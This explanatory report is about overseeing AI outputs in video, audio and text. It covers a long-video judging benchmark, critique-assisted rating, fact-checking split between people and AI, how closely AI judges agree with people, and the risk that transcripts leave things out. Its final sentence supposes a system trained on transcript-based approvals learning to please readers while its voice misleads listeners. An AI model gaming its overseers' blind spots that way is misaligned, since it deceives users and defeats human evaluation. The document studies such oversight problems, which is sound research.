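When there is too much footage to watch, a model can select the evidence. *PlaylistEval* tests AI judges on seven collections of online videos, each about 100 hours long. Every question requires evidence from two segments of up to 30 minutes. For each question, a model wrote a reference answer and four worse versions with wrong visual details, such as a colour or a gesture. These errors were meant to be undetectable from the transcript. The judge sees two of the five answers and picks the better one.

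People also judged 152 of these pairs. The researchers had another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, mark the moments in both segments that were relevant to the question or to each sentence of the reference answer. Raters watched short clips from those moments, with the differences between the two answers underlined. They chose the intended answer 93.0% of the time, and a majority of the three raters chose it for 147 of the 152 pairs. Raters typically spent 7 to 11 minutes on a task, whereas the two full segments could last an hour.

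This is good evidence that people can judge claims about very long video once they have the right moments, but much weaker evidence that a model can find those moments in ordinary use. Qwen-3.7-Plus started from two segments already known to contain the evidence, and it had the reference answer to guide it. A rater who checks a new output has neither, and clips chosen to match one answer could leave out a moment that contradicts it. The benchmark had also been filtered to exclude cases the model handled badly, because the researchers kept a set of wrong answers only if Qwen-3.7-Plus could rank them correctly from the video. No comparison group watched the segments in full, so it is unknown how often the missing footage would have changed a rater's judgment.

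Finding the evidence without such help is hard. Given only the question, the best search program placed both segments among its first ten results 37.9% of the time. The researchers examined 100 pairs that the strongest AI judges had got wrong. In about 61%, the search had never found the deciding evidence. In another 15%, it had found the right half-minute, but none of the stills from it showed the deciding moment. A person relying on the same search would have missed that evidence too, however carefully she looked at the results.

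### Critiques of code and of video descriptions

A *critique* identifies possible faults in an output, so the rater can check those instead of searching for faults herself. In 2024, OpenAI described CriticGPT, a model that wrote critiques of AI-generated code. It caught more bugs than paid reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and raised fewer false alarms. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone.

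Code suits AI critique because a reviewer can often test a complaint by running the program. Complaints about a recording are also fairly easy to check if they include a timestamp. A rater who is told that a hand may pass through a table at twelve seconds can replay that moment instead of having to spot the problem unprompted. But a list of complaints may also persuade the rater that there is nothing else to find.

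Cen and colleagues reversed the roles, so that a model writes and people criticise. Experts first label easily overlooked features of a clip, such as a shaking camera or a change of focus. A model turns the labels into a draft description. An expert then notes what is wrong or missing and how to correct it, and the model rewrites the draft. The expert revises the critique until the description is accurate, and a reviewer checks the result. Annotators earn a bonus when the reviewer finds no errors, and reviewers earn one for valid corrections.

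On a five-point scale, the project's own team gave crowd workers' descriptions 3.2, the model's drafts 3.9 and the experts' corrected versions 5.0. The perfect score is unsurprising because the experts had revised each description until they found nothing more to correct. The score shows that the descriptions met the project's standard, but outsiders might still find errors. Unlike most raters, nearly all the experts had worked in film, games or a similar field, and they had passed six exams and trained for a month. The method lets such people spend their time looking instead of writing, but it still requires people who can recognise errors.

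To measure the effect of incomplete critiques, Cen and colleagues also trained a small model on the experts' work and tested whether it could tell a corrected description from the draft. It was right 89.8% of the time. When they deleted a necessary correction from the critiques before training, accuracy fell to 56.6%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 73.1% with critiques that no reviewer had checked.

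### Dividing fact-checks between people and an AI system

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether people and an AI system can check facts better together than either can alone. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers was accurate, and the researchers had reliable labels to compare the verdicts with. Their AI rater broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with that verdict.

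The AI rater was right 87.7% of the time. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for these 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the other 1,638 raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

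The whole gain comes from those 280 sentences. The AI was right about roughly 169 of them and the majority of raters about 200, so giving them to people added some 31 correct verdicts out of 1,918. In a later experiment, raters who could also see evidence the AI had found were right about 237, which brought the total to 91.3%. Both figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, and many people in the later experiment may have had practice from earlier ones.

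A separate set of experiments compared kinds of help more fairly, using different people for each. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse than with no help |
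| The same, plus its confidence | 84% | Worse than with no help |
| Two AI arguments for opposite verdicts | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Only the quoted evidence reliably improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Raters relied too much on the AI when its verdict came with reasoning or a confidence score, despite on-screen warnings that it could be wrong. Their accuracy rose the most when the AI was right and fell the most when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Raters may have ignored the opposing arguments, which were twice as long as any other kind of help.

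Practice changed these results. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of raters, individuals working without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1%. Quoted evidence no longer made a reliable difference, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than giving them no help. A developer who tests an assistant on new raters could therefore keep using it after it has started to make raters less accurate.

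This experiment covered only text, so it can't show whether AI help narrows the differences between media. It does suggest trying short clips to help raters judge recordings. A clip is the closest equivalent of a quotation, because it gives the rater the evidence and leaves the judgment to her.

### How well AI judges match people in each medium

Developers could also leave the judging to AI, if it were equally reliable in every medium. *Judge Anything* (Pu, Wang and colleagues) compared AI judges with people on 15 tasks, including writing, image generation, video editing and making sounds. The judge chose the better of two outputs or called a tie. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on nine tasks. The table gives the share of choices on which the AI agreed with people. The *Judge Anything* figures are averages over all tasks with the same kind of output.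 The *Omni-Reward* figures are for outputs made from written prompts and exclude ties.

| AI judge | Text | Image | Video | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with a checklist (Pu and colleagues) | 75% | 74% | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-4o (Jin and colleagues) | 87% | 70% | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Jin and colleagues) | 85% | 71% | 74% | 61% |

All three judges did best with text and worst with audio, but the difference may have little to do with the medium. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people on 94% of images made from a description and 53% of edited images, a wider gap than between text and audio. The audio made from written prompts was mostly sounds such as thunder and rain, so we can learn little from these results about how well AI judges a spoken answer.

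Training explains much of the order. Jin and colleagues trained a small model on preferences about text, images and video. Its agreement with people on generated audio rose from 55% to 66%, although its training included no preferences about audio outputs. The model Cen and colleagues trained improved more at judging video descriptions, from 38.4% to 89.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 62.0%.

The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much stronger. *Scalable Oversight Across Generative Visual AI* (Lin, 2026), a thesis that includes the work on video descriptions, argues that models that process images and language now match or surpass most people at the skills being judged. They still trail people on very long video. In *PlaylistEval*, the best AI judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, picked the intended answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for people. The comparison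 favours people, who saw clips chosen using the reference answer, while the AI judges saw 128 stills that a search had picked from 100 hours of video. But finding the evidence is only part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave three weaker AI judges only the two relevant segments, the best of them improved from 67.5% to just 73.6%.

It is harder to say whether AI judges make their errors in the same media as people. Most of these studies treat people's choices as the right answers, so an AI judge that overlooks the same flaw as people is scored as correct. People also did better with voices than with faces in some studies and worse in others, so their results give no consistent ranking of media.

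How much an AI judge improves oversight depends on whether it misses the same flaws as people do. Suppose a rater and an AI judge each catch 60% of flaws. If their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. If they miss the same flaws, together they still catch only 60%. For facts in text, Jain and colleagues found that people's accuracy fell less than the AI's on sentences that were difficult for the AI, which shows that their misses only partly overlap. To find out whether this holds for sound and video, researchers would have to give people and AI judges the same recordings with known flaws.

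### When the converter leaves something out

The main objection to conversion is that the rater depends on the converter. She may spot a wrong word in a transcript because the sentence sounds odd, but she can't spot a missing sentence if the text around it still makes sense. Selected clips and critiques have the same problem, because neither shows her what the model passed over. A rater who struggles with an hour of audio at least knows it, whereas a clean transcript may make her confident in a verdict based on incomplete evidence.

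Developers can test a converter by comparing some of its results with the originals, but finding rare errors this way can take many comparisons. Suppose a transcription program drops a serious statement from one recording in a hundred. A person who checks 100 randomly chosen recordings has a 63% chance of encountering at least one such omission. For a 95% chance, she needs to check about 300, which takes 300 hours of listening if each recording lasts an hour. If she overlooks 40% of the omissions she encounters, she needs about 500 recordings for a 95% chance of noticing one.

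Such checks show how often the converter fails, but they don't fix the unchecked transcripts. Among 10,000 recordings there would be about 100 serious omissions, and a check of 500 would find about three. Checkers also have to work in the original medium, with its demands on memory and attention. Conversion reduces how much listening a developer has to pay for, but the reliability of the process still depends partly on how well people listen.

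A second, independent conversion program can help people find omissions, because they can listen to the passages where the two programs disagree. If each program omits 5% of the important statements and their omissions are unrelated, they will disagree about nearly one important statement in ten, and both will omit only 0.25%. The developer pays for two conversions and for the time it takes to settle the disagreements. But two programs trained on similar data may fail on the same accents or noisy passages. If half of each program's omissions have a shared cause, both will miss at least 2.5% of the important statements, ten times as many as when the omissions are unrelated.

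Using models from different companies lowers this risk. *PlaylistEval* used one company's model to write the questions and other companies' models to check them, but then relied on Qwen-3.7-Plus both to vet the answers and to choose the raters' clips.

Independent converters can still all lose the same information if they convert the output to the same form. Ten transcription programs could agree on every word of the answer about ibuprofen and all omit the laugh. To catch it, someone has to listen to the recording, or the developer has to use a converter that reports tone. Developers therefore have to decide in advance which properties of the original could mislead a user, and check those in a form that preserves them. If they also train the system on raters' approvals, some of those raters should have heard or watched the original. Otherwise the system could learn to satisfy people who read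 the transcript while its voice gives listeners a different impression.
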